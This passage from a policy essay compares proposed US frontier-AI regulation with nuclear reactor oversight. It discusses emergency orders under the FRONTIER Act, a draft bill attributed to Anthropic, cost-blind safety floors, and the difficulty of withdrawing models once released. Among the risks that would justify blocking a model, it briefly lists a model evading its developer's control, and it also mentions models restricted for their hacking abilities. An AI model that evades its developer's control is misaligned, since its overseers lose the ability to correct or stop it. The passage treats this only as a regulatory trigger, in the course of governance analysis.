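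The July bill also made an order hard to maintain. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. Those limits protect developers from orders that are no longer needed. But they also require officials to justify a final order again every 90 days, with no similar requirement to justify leaving a model unrestricted.

Appeals would have been as uneven as they are at the NRC. A developer could demand a hearing and later go to court. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Members of the public could report incidents, but the bill gave them no hearing if they thought the Secretary had wrongly refused to act.

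A high bar for emergency action can even reduce the government's existing powers. The July bill made its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In October, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, circulated a draft bill in Congress that raised the same concern. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

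Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic called its proposals sensible policies that it had advocated since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company said it would revise the bill after further criticism from safety advocates. A developer had proposed the threshold at which the government could stop that developer's own products. That does not make the threshold wrong, but it explains why a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had asked the Senate in September to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards.

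### Why AI might be different

An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise than the NRC has reactors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that at this scale, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The same team could test every important model and compare the results. That would make it easier to notice if the regulator required a safeguard from one company and excused another.

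The other differences between AI and reactors have had less attention in these debates. Many disputes at the NRC concern expensive changes to plants built decades ago. AI developers replace their models within months, so a regulator could often apply a new requirement to the next model while its developer was still designing it. If compliance costs less, officials have less reason to let cost influence the label.

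Withdrawing a model is also easier than closing a reactor. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off access within hours and offer customers an older version. The July FRONTIER Act would have allowed orders limited to certain users or purposes, so the Secretary could have blocked the invented model's hacking abilities without withdrawing it from everyone. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. The office called the method awkward, which suggests the legal basis was a bigger obstacle than the shutdown. Officials can reasonably act on weaker evidence when they can reverse a mistaken order in a few days.

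The lack of a long operating record could also help. Congress has not yet given frontier models anything like the presumption of safety that a compliant reactor has. It could require developers to make the case for safety before each release. It could also label every requirement from the start as either part of the floor or an improvement beyond it, which the NRC never did consistently.

### Why the fights would probably return

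The same lack of a record makes the floor harder to define. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for private verifiers on the ground that the necessary tests "don't exist yet" and that nobody can say when testers have done enough to call a model safe. The NRC has argued about whether a reactor's risk is 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 100,000 a year, but experts may disagree about whether a new AI model could cause a particular kind of disaster at all. The developer and its critics could each find a respectable estimate to support their position.

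Rapid change in AI would also reopen the argument far more often. The Commission expected to redefine adequate protection only rarely, and reactors changed little in the meantime. An AI regulator might have to reconsider its thresholds several times a year, and each time people could suspect that money had affected the result. Slow rulemaking could instead leave the rules out of date. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time developers could have replaced their models more than once.

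Having only a few developers makes supervision easier but gives each one more influence. Developers know more about their models than any outsider and may employ most of the relevant experts. A private verifier would have about five potential clients and could hardly afford to lose one. The July FRONTIER Act tried to limit this dependence with licensing and conflict-of-interest rules. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that even a government requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. If the regulator depended on a company's own tests, it would be in much the same position as the NRC was when it revised the design basis threat in 2003.

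The advantage of easy withdrawal shrinks as people come to depend on a model. A year after release, hospitals might use the invented model to protect their networks, and shutting it down could leave them open to attack. The developer could then describe the cost of a shutdown order as a danger to patients. The danger may be real, and a regulator would have to take it seriously, but doing so would bring the model's benefits back into a decision that was supposed to ignore them. Withdrawal may also be impossible if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. An order could bind the developer and others who cooperate with it, but it could not recall every copy.

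Supporters of the FRONTIER Act's approach could reasonably object that AI should not have a cost-blind floor. If a model would help cure a common disease, delaying it to remove a small risk might kill more people than it saved. Judge Williams made the same objection about energy from reactors, and it is probably stronger for AI, whose benefits could be larger and arrive sooner. If officials weigh benefits openly, the public can at least see what they are doing. But the people who gain from a model may not be the ones who would die in the disaster, and the benefits come from forecasts that its developer has a strong incentive to inflate. In the example, weighing benefits would have allowed an attack that killed 200 people every three years.

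A cost-blind floor would therefore work best before release, when changes are cheap, few people depend on the model and the developer still has to make the case that it is safe. After release, an AI regulator would face most of the NRC's problems and have less reliable estimates of the danger. None of the four designs would entirely prevent cost from influencing safety decisions, but a published risk limit and capability tests run by someone other than the developer would make that influence easier to detect than if the regulator relied on unexplained judgement.
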